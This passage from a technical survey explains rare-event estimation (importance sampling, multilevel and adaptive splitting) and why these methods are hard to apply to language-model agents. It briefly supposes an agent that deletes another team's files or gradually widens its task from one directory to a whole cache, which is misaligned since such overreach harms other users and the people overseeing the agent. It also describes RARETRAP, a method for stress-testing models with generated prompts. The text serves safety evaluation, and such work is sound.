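A perfect drift does exist. Let q(x) be the value function, the probability that a run now at x will end in the failure. (With a deadline, q also depends on the time left.) Chemists call it the committor. Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, give the drift of a diffusion conditioned on reaching its target, which in the notation used here is

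b(x) + ε ∇ln q(x)

The gradient ∇ln q points in the direction in which ln q rises fastest. Under this drift, every run fails and every weight equals p, so a single run would give p exactly. For small noise, q(x) is roughly exp(−I(x)/ε), where I(x) is the minimum action over paths from x to failure, and the added push becomes −∇I(x). For the drone, this push is 2x, which Dupuis and colleagues tried.

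The difficulty is that q at the starting point is p, the number we want to estimate, so in practice people approximate q. Du and colleagues train neural networks to do this for systems as large as a small protein in water, with thousands of atoms.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting does not change the drift, which helps when the simulator is a large program that is hard for its users to modify. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces the idea to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. In a diffusion, the stages are rising levels of the score function, with every failing state at or above the last level. For the drone, the score could be the distance from the middle. The user starts N runs and saves the full state of each, including the elapsed time, when it crosses the first level. Runs that do not cross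 it in time drop out. The user then draws N states at random from the saved ones, allowing repeats, continues a run from each toward the next level, and repeats this process up to the last level. As before, the product of the fractions of runs that pass each level estimates p.

In the earlier example, p = 10⁻⁶ is split into six stages with probability 0.1 each. If N is now 1,000 runs per stage, the squared relative error of one stage is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the stages are independent, their squared errors approximately add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is about 23%. Direct Monte Carlo needs 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or about 18.5 million, full runs for the same error, while the six stages use 6,000 partial runs in total. The error is usually larger than this because the stages are not independent: many runs at the later levels descend from the same few ancestors.

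Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, notes that for a fixed number of levels the variance is lowest when all stages have the same probability. If a badly placed level gives one stage a probability of 10⁻⁴, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs passes it, which makes the estimate zero.

In an older variant, each run that crosses a level splits into a set number of copies, which share its weight. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) shows that the estimate is unbiased exactly when the copies' shares add up to 1 on average. The number of runs may grow exponentially. For example, if each crossing produces ten copies and one run in five reaches the next level, the number of runs doubles at every level. However, no run can weigh more than 1, so splitting cannot produce a weight like the drone run's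 440,000.

### Levels set from the samples

Good levels are hard to place in advance, since the stage probabilities are unknown. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader proposed in 2007, finds them during the simulation. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyse a version that replaces one run at a time. The algorithm first simulates N complete runs and notes the highest score that each one reached. It deletes the run with the lowest maximum, z, and picks one of the others at random. It copies that run up to the moment when its score first exceeded z, and continues the copy with fresh noise. It repeats this until every run has reached the failure. If this takes J rounds, the estimate is

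(1 − 1/N)ᴶ

because each deletion marks a level that N − 1 of the N runs passed. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, J is about 13,800. In the ideal case the relative error is √(ln(1/p)/N), or about 12%, at a cost of about 14,800 whole and partial runs. Spreading the same number of partial runs over six fixed levels would give about 15%.

The algorithm can also delete several runs per round and simulate their replacements in parallel. *Approximating committor functions* (2026) explains that deleting the same number each round keeps the stage probabilities equal, which lowers the variance.

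A computer simulates in discrete time steps, so two runs can have the same maximum score, for instance if a copy never rises above the point where it branched off. The algorithm must then delete all the tied runs and use their number in the formula. If all N runs tie, no runs are left to copy and the estimate is zero. The user must include that zero when averaging over repetitions. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that under these rules the estimate is unbiased for any number of runs and any score function.

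An estimator of p is unbiased if its average over endless repetitions of the whole procedure equals p, but a few repetitions can still mislead. Del Moral and Garnier's method is a relative of splitting that copies high-scoring runs and drops low-scoring ones as time advances. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Rare Events*, Johansen, Del Moral and Doucet tested it on a Gaussian random walk with a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 1,000 runs per repetition, nine of ten repetitions never reached the failure, so they gave an estimate of zero, and the tenth gave an estimate about 39 times too high. With 20,000 runs, five of the ten still missed the failure. Bréhier and colleagues describe a related problem known as "apparent bias", in which different score functions give confidence intervals that do not overlap even though every estimate is unbiased.

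### The ideal score

How far a single estimate strays depends mostly on the score function. Cérou and colleagues prove a formula for the variance when N is large:

N × variance ≈ p² ln(1/p) + 2 ∫ V(z) p(z) |dp(z)|

Here p(z) is the probability that a run reaches level z, and V(z) is the variance of the value function q among the states in which runs first cross that level. The second term is therefore the extra error from treating states with the same score alike when their probabilities of ending in the failure differ. It is zero if those probabilities are equal at every score, as they are when the score function is q itself.

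Esclapez and colleagues report that with the worst score, N times the variance can reach 2p(1 − p), twice the figure for direct Monte Carlo. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the relative error is about 12% with the ideal score, about 4,500% with the worst, and about 3,200% with direct Monte Carlo.

A score can look sensible and still work poorly. For example, if the hazard lies behind a partition with a gap at the far end, and the score is straight-line closeness to the hazard, splitting will keep the drones that press against the partition and delete those heading for the gap. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) describes the need to know a good score in advance as the typical disadvantage of splitting.

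Esclapez and colleagues built their score from earlier simulations. They began with noise strong enough to make collapses common, fitted an average path through the collapses, and scored each state by its progress along that path. In each of nine rounds, they then weakened the noise by a fifth, ran splitting with the latest score, and fitted the path again. The resulting score worked better than the obvious choice, the strength of the circulation.

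### What the methods draw on

These results rest on four properties of a diffusion, and the two methods need them to different degrees.

| Property | Importance sampling with a changed drift | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous path must cross every intermediate level | Not needed | Needed only for efficiency |
| Nearby states have similar prospects | Needed only for efficiency | Needed only for efficiency |
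| The noise has a known density | Needed for correct weights | Not needed |
| One can copy the full state and continue from it | Not needed | Needed for an unbiased estimate |

A continuous path cannot skip a level, so the user can place levels close enough together to make every stage easy. Cérou and colleagues assume continuous paths in their variance formula, but Bréhier and colleagues prove that splitting is unbiased without this assumption. Their result therefore holds even for a system that jumps from a low score straight to the failure, though the levels then save little or no work.

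Nearby states have similar chances of failure, which makes it possible to learn from a limited sample. A run that came close to the wall is evidence of what other runs near the same place will do, so a smooth score function can rank states that no earlier run has visited. The perfect drift also depends on this similarity, because ∇ln q is a useful guide only if q changes gradually between nearby states.

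The weights that correct an importance-sampling estimate depend on the density of the noise. A user who can run a simulator but cannot calculate how probable its random shocks were under the original and altered drifts cannot compute these weights. Splitting only requires running the simulator as it is.

Copying is the only property in the table that splitting requires. The saved state must satisfy the Markov property, which means that, given that state, the future does not depend on anything else in the past. For the simplified drone, the position and elapsed time are enough. A more realistic simulation would also have to save the velocity, the autopilot's internal memory and the current state of the wind. If the saved state omits any of these, the copies continue with the wrong probabilities and the estimate is biased, and adding more runs does not remove the bias.

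## How discrete decisions break those methods

The drone in the corridor could fail only if gusts gradually pushed it to a wall. In many other machines, a stuck valve or broken sensor can suddenly make likely an accident that was almost impossible a moment before. Engineers struggled with such failures long before language-model agents existed. Their experience shows why a rare choice early in a run can stop splitting from working, and what one must know about a system to fix the method.

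### A rare switch followed by an easy failure

A hybrid system has a continuous state, such as a position, and a discrete mode that determines how the state evolves. In a switching diffusion, the mode θ sets the drift:

dX = b_θ(X) dt + √ε dW

While the system is in mode i, its probability of switching to mode j within a short time h is about λᵢⱼ(X)h. *Sequential Monte Carlo Simulation of Rare Event Probability in Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Krystul and Blom, 2005) extended splitting to diffusions that rarely switch modes. *Interacting Particle System based estimation of reach probability* (Ma and Blom) studied splitting for a more general class of hybrid systems. *Marginalization for rare event simulation in switching diffusions* (Goswami and Le Gland, 2014) describes the difficulty. The system can fail in its normal mode, which is very unlikely, or it can enter a degraded mode, which is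 rare but makes failure easy.

In the drone example, with a ten-second flight and ε = 0.05, gusts alone push the drone into a wall with a probability of about 10⁻⁷. Suppose one drone in 100,000 takes off with its position sensor reversed, so the autopilot steers it away from the middle and the drift is +X. Such a drone always gets close to a wall. A pilot takes over just in time in half of these flights, and the other half crash. The reversed sensor therefore adds 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability, raising the total to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, and causes about 98% of all crashes.

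A user who doesn't know about the fault runs splitting with 1,000 drones per stage. The score is the distance from the middle, and a healthy drone passes each of the seven levels with probability 0.1. A drone either has the fault from take-off or never has it, so a faulty drone can first appear only in the first stage. The chance that any of the 1,000 drones has the fault is about 1%. In the other 99% of runs, all the drones and their copies are healthy, and the estimate is near 10⁻⁷, about fifty times too low.

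In the remaining 1%, one drone has the fault. It passes level after level while most of the others drop out, so its copies multiply. They make up about 10 of the 1,000 drones in the second stage, 90 in the third, 500 in the fourth and nearly all by the end. The estimate is near 5 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times too high, because the calculation treats a fault that affects one drone in 100,000 as if it affected one in 1,000.

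The average over many repetitions is correct, since 1% of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is 5 × 10⁻⁶, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. A few repetitions usually won't reveal this. If the user repeats the procedure ten times, there is a 90% chance that all ten estimates lie near 10⁻⁷, each with a stated relative error of about 25%. To bring the true relative error down to 10%, the sample must contain about 100 reversed sensors. That takes about 9,600 repetitions and a total of 67 million partial flights, while direct Monte Carlo would need about 20 million full flights.

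The problem is that the score measures only a drone's distance from the middle. Splitting therefore treats a healthy drone and a faulty drone alike when they reach the first level, even though the healthy one has about a one-in-a-million chance of crashing and the faulty one has a one-in-two chance.

Bréhier and colleagues observed the same pattern in a system with no discrete modes, a diffusion that can move from one valley to another through either of two channels. They used closeness to the target as the score and repeated adaptive multilevel splitting six million times, with 100 runs per repetition. At the weakest noise they report for this test, the 100 highest estimates accounted for about nine-tenths of the average of all six million. In most repetitions where any run reached the target, all the successful runs used the same channel.

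### Repairs for systems with known modes

Goswami and Le Gland's remedy is to stop sampling the mode. Each simulated drone instead carries the probability πᵢ that it is in mode i, given the path it has flown so far. This set of probabilities is known as the Wonham filter. The drone moves with the average drift b̄ = Σ πᵢbᵢ(X), and the probabilities change according to

dπᵢ = Σⱼ πⱼλⱼᵢ(X) dt + πᵢ(bᵢ − b̄)(dX − b̄ dt)/ε

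The sum moves probability between modes at the switching rates. The other term is Bayes' rule in continuous time, so πᵢ rises when the drone moves further in the direction favoured by mode i than the average drift predicts.

For the drone, this equation has a simple solution. If it started in the middle and is now x metres away after t seconds, the odds that its sensor is reversed are about

10⁻⁵ × exp(x²/ε − t)

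After three seconds, a drone 50 centimetres from the middle has about one chance in 14,000 of having a reversed sensor. At 80 centimetres the chance is 15%, and at 90 centimetres it is 84%. Splitting now works, because no stage has to produce a one-in-100,000 event. All 1,000 drones start with the same small probability of a reversed sensor, and it rises for those that stray outwards, until their average drift is towards the wall.

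Goswami and Le Gland prove that, for large numbers of runs, the filter never increases the variance. They report no simulations, and they caution that the filter adds computation at every step, so whether it is worth using depends on the system. It suits the drone because a reversed sensor produces much the same path as a series of unlucky gusts. If the fault instead threw the drone at the wall in a tenth of a second, hardly any healthy drone would follow a similar path, and the filter would help much less.

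Power stations are a purer case of the problem, because nothing random happens between switches. Temperature, pressure and water level follow differential equations that depend on which components are working. The only random events are a component breaking, returning to service after a repair, or failing to respond to a command. Mathematicians call this kind of system a piecewise deterministic Markov process.

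*Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2019) tests a method related to splitting that copies and drops runs at fixed times. One example is a room with two heaters, where the second takes over if the first breaks. Each heater has a 1% chance of not starting when needed, and the system fails if the temperature drops below zero, which happens with a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 runs per estimate, the method's variance was four to six times that of direct Monte Carlo. In a second example, a dam with two valves that can stick, the variance was almost thirty times that of direct Monte Carlo.

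Using the method gave worse results than not using it because the copies did not differ. Heaters rarely break, so between one selection and the next nearly every copy of a run followed exactly the same temperature curve, and these identical copies provided no more information than a single copy would.

The team's repair computes the uneventful continuation of each run and its exact probability once, then forces all the other copies to depart from that continuation at some point. The weights correct for the forcing. In the heated room, the variance fell to about a tenth of that from ordinary copying and less than half of that from direct Monte Carlo. But each estimate took 2.7 times as long as with direct Monte Carlo, which nearly cancelled the gain. For the dam, the repaired method was still about 40 times less efficient than direct Monte Carlo.

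Importance sampling has done much better on such systems. The user simulates a more fragile plant, in which components break more often, and reweights the runs. The ideal proposal, which Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2017) derived in *On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process*, depends on the value function q. If q⁺ is the average value of q just after an immediate switch, then

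ideal switching rate = original rate × q⁺/q

If a switch now would make failure k times as likely, the proposal should make switches k times as frequent. A similar ratio determines which mode the system switches to. These ratios replace the gradient of ln q used for a diffusion, but they do not require q to be smooth. For the drone, a reversed sensor raises the failure probability from 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.5, a factor of about 98,000, so the ideal proposal would reverse the sensor in 98% of flights.

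Nobody knows q in advance, but engineers usually know which combinations of broken parts are dangerous. *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues, 2022) uses this knowledge to build its proposals. Its main test case is a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel, with three cooling lines, two water sources, a main power supply and three emergency generators. A path set is a group of components that keeps the pool safe as long as all of them work, and it is minimal if removing any component would lose that guarantee. The pool has eight minimal path sets and can fail only if each contains a broken part. The researchers approximated q by a function that rises with the number of damaged path sets, and in each round they refitted it to the failures found so far.

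In the standard version of the test, 10,000 weighted runs gave a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.03 × 10⁻⁵. Ten million direct runs gave a wider interval, 1.51 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.03 × 10⁻⁵. The variance per run was more than 10,000 times lower with weighting than with direct simulation. A cruder proposal, which counted broken components without regard to their roles, reduced the variance by a factor of about 200. In a version with more reliable components, 10,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Direct Monte Carlo would have needed about 2.4 billion runs to reach the same precision.

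Discrete switches alone therefore do not break these methods. Chennetier and colleagues had a complete list of components, their failure rates, and a diagram showing which components could replace which others.

### Conditions that agents do not meet

An agent can make an error similar to the reversed sensor. Suppose it records the wrong owner for a build-cache directory early in a run. Every later step may be sensible given that note, but the run is now likely to end with the agent deleting a file that another team is using. The fixes for drones and power stations are hard to apply here because they rely on properties that text mostly lacks.

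Text lacks the natural distance that physical states have. Two drone positions a centimetre apart carry similar risks of failure, but two deletion commands can differ by one character in a file name, and only one of them does harm. A one-line command and a twenty-line script can also delete the same file while sharing almost no tokens. A useful score for splitting must therefore reflect what a text is likely to lead to, which its wording predicts poorly.

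The definition of failure often does not supply such a score either, because many agent failures are yes-or-no events. Yang and colleagues point out that classical methods usually define failure as a quantity passing a threshold, such as a queue growing too long, so the same quantity measures how close a run has come to failing. If the score is instead 0 for every run that has not failed and 1 for every run that has, splitting has a single level and is the same as direct Monte Carlo.

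The value function would be the ideal score, and for text it obeys an exact equation:

q(text) = Σ P(token | text) × q(text + token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so solving the equation requires following every possible continuation to its end. Yang and colleagues add that training a second model to predict q is itself a rare-event problem, because only one ordinary run in 1/p produces a failure to learn from. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead applies splitting to vectors of real numbers, for which gradients exist.

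The probability of failure, q, can also change sharply at a single token. In a diffusion, q changes less over a shorter time step, so the user can always add another level, but an agent's shortest step is one token. If a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ leads to failure half the time, and failure is otherwise impossible, q jumps from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 when the model writes that token. No score can place a level between those two values. If few runs reach the point where the model can write the token, splitting may still help more of them get there, but each run then has only a 10⁻⁵ chance of writing it.

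The copies may not differ, as in the heated room. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9999 at each of the next 100 steps, about 990 of 1,000 copies will write the same 100 tokens.

Identical copies also have identical scores, and so do many different texts if the score takes only a few values, such as the number of warning signs so far. Ties are harmless if the algorithm handles them correctly. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version of adaptive splitting that always replaced exactly one run, even when several were tied for last place. The true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the faulty version estimated 1.4 × 10⁻¹², almost a hundred times too low. They chose a coarse time step to make the error visible and note that it disappears as the step shrinks, but the step from one token to the next can't be made smaller.

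An agent's next token depends on everything in its context. The process is still Markov if the saved state includes the entire text and the state of the environment, but that makes the state enormous. A drone's state is a handful of numbers, and simulations repeatedly pass close to the same values, so what the user learns from one flight applies to others. An agent that has written a few hundred tokens, however, is almost certainly in a state that no earlier run has visited. A score based on the last few lines will also miss earlier instructions that may determine whether the next command is a failure, such as a rule 50,000 tokens back that one directory is off limits.

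Because each token's distribution depends on all the text before it, the proposal in importance sampling must alter a different distribution after every possible text, and these changes must be coordinated. Small mismatches at each token multiply over a run, which can leave a few runs with nearly all the weight.

The theory of efficient proposals and levels also assumes that noise is weak enough for almost all failures to follow the most likely path. Dean and Dupuis assume a similar scaling in their analysis of splitting. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, show that the levels must be consistent with the most likely path to the failure, and that even with consistent levels, splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency. In 2017, Chraibi and colleagues judged this theory hard to adapt even to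 power stations, whose control systems switch components on and off at fixed thresholds.

A language model's sampling temperature, T, resembles the noise in these methods, but the theory applies only when T is close to zero. A token whose score is Δ below the top token's is less probable than the top token by a factor of exp(−Δ/T). As T approaches zero, the probability of a failing text falls off as exp(−G/T), where G is the sum of these gaps, and the failing text with the smallest G dominates. People run agents at a fixed temperature such as 0.7 or 1, where the number of failing texts matters as much as the size of their gaps. If a failure can happen in 10,000 wordings, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, its total probability is p = 10⁻⁶, and a proposal that steers towards only one of these wordings covers one ten-thousandth of it. Lowering the temperature to make the theory apply would change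 the agent whose failures the user wants to measure.

Finally, Goswami and Le Gland's filter needs a finite list of modes, with a drift and switching rates for each, and nobody can write such a list for an agent. The heated room has nine modes, since each of its two heaters can be on, off or broken. An agent's counterpart to a mode might be a misread instruction, a wrong assumption about who owns a file, or a plan that leaves out a check. These have no sharp boundaries between them, and no table gives their rates.

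Models of human operators avoid the problem by simplifying the operator's decisions. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018) models an airliner flying between two mountains with a faulty altimeter. The pilot's only task is to notice the fault and climb, so a single random reaction time, with a mean of 30 seconds, describes everything the pilot does. A single random variable like this cannot describe the behaviour of a language model that can issue any command.

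Fault trees also require the assumption that breaking another component never makes the system safer, which Chennetier and colleagues state explicitly. This is reasonable for pumps and generators but false for agents, because a second error can cancel the first. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong file to delete and then misspells its name deletes nothing.

### What agents make easier

Some failures don't depend on a single token. Yang and colleagues' definition of a rare event covers abrupt, local mistakes as well as small shifts in meaning that build up over a whole run. For example, an agent might gradually widen its task from one team's directory to a neighbouring one and then to the whole cache. A monitor could score these stages, so splitting might work for failures of this kind.

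*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that scores for text can work. It applies a form of splitting to generated text and computes scores from the model's internal representation of the latest token. In eight settings, using four different layers of the network, the average estimate for one event was between 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and at most 5% of the estimates were zero. In seven of the eight, however, the reported spread was larger than the average estimate, which could mean that a few very high estimates pulled up the average. An event with a probability near 10⁻⁴ is also common enough to check by direct sampling, so these results provide little evidence about how well splitting works at 10⁻⁷.

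Importance sampling needs the density of the noise, which is unusually easy to obtain for language models. Chraibi and colleagues (2017) studied systems in which some switches happen at random times and others exactly when a temperature or pressure reaches a threshold, so they first had to construct a mathematical measure under which the weights of their runs were well defined. Text does not require this step, and anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the weight of a run exactly. The environment's randomness need not be known, as long as the proposal distribution leaves it unchanged. For example, the probability that a web service times out is then the same under the original and proposal distributions, so it cancels. Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so their customers cannot calculate the weights.

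If the user knows where the rare switch can occur, they can also use its exact probability instead of waiting for a rare random draw, as with the Wonham filter. Suppose that failures occur only after one particular token, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵ at a point that every run reaches. The user can read this probability from the model's output, insert the token, and let the agent continue 100 times. If about half of the continuations fail, the estimate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 10%. Direct Monte Carlo would need 20 million full runs for the same precision, rather than 100 partial ones.

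The same approach could work when all the copies write the same text. The probability of the most likely continuation is the product of its token probabilities, so the user can count that continuation once, with its exact weight, and force the remaining copies to differ from it, as the 2019 team did for the heated room.

All of this depends on knowing which token matters. A run may contain thousands of tokens, each with tens of thousands of alternatives, and the harmless-looking note about who owns a directory may come long before the deletion. The fuel-pool engineers could read the dangerous combinations off a diagram, but for an agent, finding them takes most of the effort. If the search misses one, the estimate will be too low, and the stated error will not account for the omission.

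Splitting requires copying both the model's state and the environment. The model's state is easy to copy because the software only has to save the text so far and the sampling settings. The environment is harder. Software can restore a file system from a snapshot, but it cannot unsend an email or repair a cup that a robot has dropped.

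## Treating text as points in a continuous space

Text has no natural measure of distance, but a language model represents it as vectors. The model looks up a vector for each token (its embedding), and each layer turns these vectors into new ones, the activations. The model uses the last activation to score every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the most probable next one. Distances and gradients can be computed for vectors, so several research groups have tried to apply methods for continuous systems to them. Each group made a different part of the problem continuous, and each approach has a different drawback.

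### Gradients that suggest which token to change

Wu and Hilton (2024) were the first to formally state the problem for language models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They specify an exact input distribution and ask how likely the model's output is to have some yes-or-no property. In their experiments, the property was that the next token was a particular target token. The models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input, a string of independently drawn tokens such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

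The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. For each model and each of eight input distributions, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 65,500 inputs. With that many inputs, direct Monte Carlo would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

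Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) represents the choice of token at each position as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the target's score with respect to this list estimates how much the score would rise if a different token stood there. The proposal then gives each token a probability proportional to

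original probability × exp(s/T)

where s is the token's average gradient and T is a tuning constant. Since the gradients depend on the other tokens in the input, the method alternates between drawing inputs from the current proposal and updating s.

ITGIS still draws each token independently, so it cannot represent a target that becomes likely only when, for example, the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) can, because it takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its original probability times exp(target's score/T).

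Both methods use the continuous space only for the search. The samples are real inputs, and weights correct for the altered distribution. The gradient can mislead the search because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. If the search never finds an input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs without searching for such inputs. It records the last activation each time and splits it into two parts, its position along a direction that favours the target and everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of these for which the model would output the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent. If both parts matter equally, QLD needs roughly 1/√p inputs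 instead of 1/p. It can also work when searching is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The table shows each method's average loss, where lower is better. The loss is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p̂ is the estimate of p. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4.

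| Model | Best constant guess | Gaussian fit to the score gap | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size, with ITGIS best on the smallest model and MHIS best on the other two. Wu and Hilton think MHIS does better on the larger models because they respond less linearly to individual tokens. QLD's loss fell with more samples but levelled off above those of the importance-sampling methods, so they attribute the gap to QLD's independence assumption.

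These results make methods that often return zero look better than they would in practice. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. A developer with a real model would not know the true probabilities and could not make this adjustment.

### Splitting among activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, tests GA-AMLS on the same models and targets. GA-AMLS applies adaptive splitting to the last activation. Its splitting criterion is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the target ranks first when this difference reaches zero.

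The method first records 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs and whitens them, changing coordinates so that each coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. It then fits a distribution π to the whitened activations, modeling each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. Splitting starts with 2,000 activations. At each level, the method keeps the 40% with the highest scores and replaces the rest with copies of them. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about 23 levels.

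Copies of a drone separate because fresh gusts act on each one. Copies of an activation would stay identical, so GA-AMLS has to move them. It proposes 900 small moves per level, each of the form

new point = u + h ∇ln π(u) + √(2h) × Gaussian noise

where u is the current point and h sets the step size. It rejects any move that takes the score below the current level, and it rejects some others so that the points keep the distribution π above that level. The gradient pulls points towards typical activations, not towards the failure. Only the rising levels push them towards the failure.

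This approach replaces text with points in a continuous space, some of which may not correspond to any possible input. The estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the tails. On random hexadecimal strings, such a mismatch made some estimates far too low.

In the comparison, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD's estimates were generally too high, and the error grew as the targets became rarer. GA-AMLS came closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more between targets.

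QLD's overestimates arise because whitening removes correlation but not dependence. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated parts would also be independent and QLD's recombination would be valid, but real activations have heavy tails and extreme outliers. Suppose the two parts are uncorrelated and each is extreme on one input in 1,000, equally often positive and negative, but they are never extreme on the same input. If the target requires both parts to be extreme and positive, its true probability is zero, but QLD would estimate it as (1/2,000)², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. GA-AMLS only partly avoids this problem, because π also treats the coordinates as independent. The heavy tails of π do help, since versions with a Gaussian π typically had about five times the loss in tuning.

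### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

To compare methods that sometimes return zero, the same paper proposes a new scoring rule, the shifted-power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂

Because of the factor in front, a tenfold error gives about the same loss whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The constant α sets how heavily the rule penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low both give a loss of about 3. Wu and Hilton used the rule with α = 2 and ε = 0, which penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The rule is also proper, meaning that nobody can reduce their expected loss by reporting a number other than their honest estimate.

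The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD outperformed GA-AMLS because its errors were mostly in the direction that the loss penalizes less. A developer worried about missing a dangerous failure might therefore reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is more biased.

With the ε used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero still incurs a large loss, about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. This largely explains why importance sampling did badly here without Wu and Hilton's adjustment, although it performed best with it. The true probabilities of the rarest targets are also uncertain, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of a target with probability 10⁻⁹.

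### From a Gaussian vector to a prompt

RARETRAP, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, makes the input continuous but still sends real text to the model.

1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent Gaussian numbers.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate z by a fixed random rotation and map it to a point in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. The mapping uses the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings.
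3. Replace each point with the nearest token in the surrogate's vocabulary.
4. Join the 40 tokens into a prompt and send it to the model under test.
5. Measure the severity of the answer. One measure is its length in tokens, and another approaches 1 as the answer repeats the same short sequences.

The point for position ℓ is μ + C^½ Q R_ℓ z, where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the embeddings, Q maps 200 dimensions into the embedding space, and R_ℓ is the rotation.

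RARETRAP finds rare severe answers with subset simulation, a form of splitting for random inputs that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 and that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. The algorithm draws 1,000 vectors and sets the first threshold so that the 100 most severe answers pass. Each of those 100 vectors then starts a chain of nine more. To add a vector, the algorithm randomly nudges the coordinates of the previous one, in a way that preserves the Gaussian distribution, and queries the model. If the new answer falls below the threshold, the chain repeats its previous vector. This takes 900 queries and produces a new set of 1,000 vectors that all pass. The algorithm then repeats the process with a higher threshold.

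For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, an answer counted as a failure if it reached 20,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and 33.5% of the final set failed. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 queries, and the same number of independent prompts would have contained about one failure. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 queries. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used the whole budget and the model returned no visible text. Both models sampled their answers at random, so these probabilities reflect randomness in both the answers and the prompts.

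Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models, making 40 estimates across different surrogates and both measures of severity. The procedure stops after 200 prompts if at least 20 of them fail. Sixteen estimates stopped at that point, so they are direct Monte Carlo estimates of failures that were not rare. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 queries, and the lowest failure probability estimated was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. In four settings, the team compared the average of five repetitions with direct Monte Carlo, and the two agreed. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

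The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The table gives the probability of a 20,000-token answer for five of the models, first using the model itself as the surrogate and then using Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model under test | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.019 | 0.090 |
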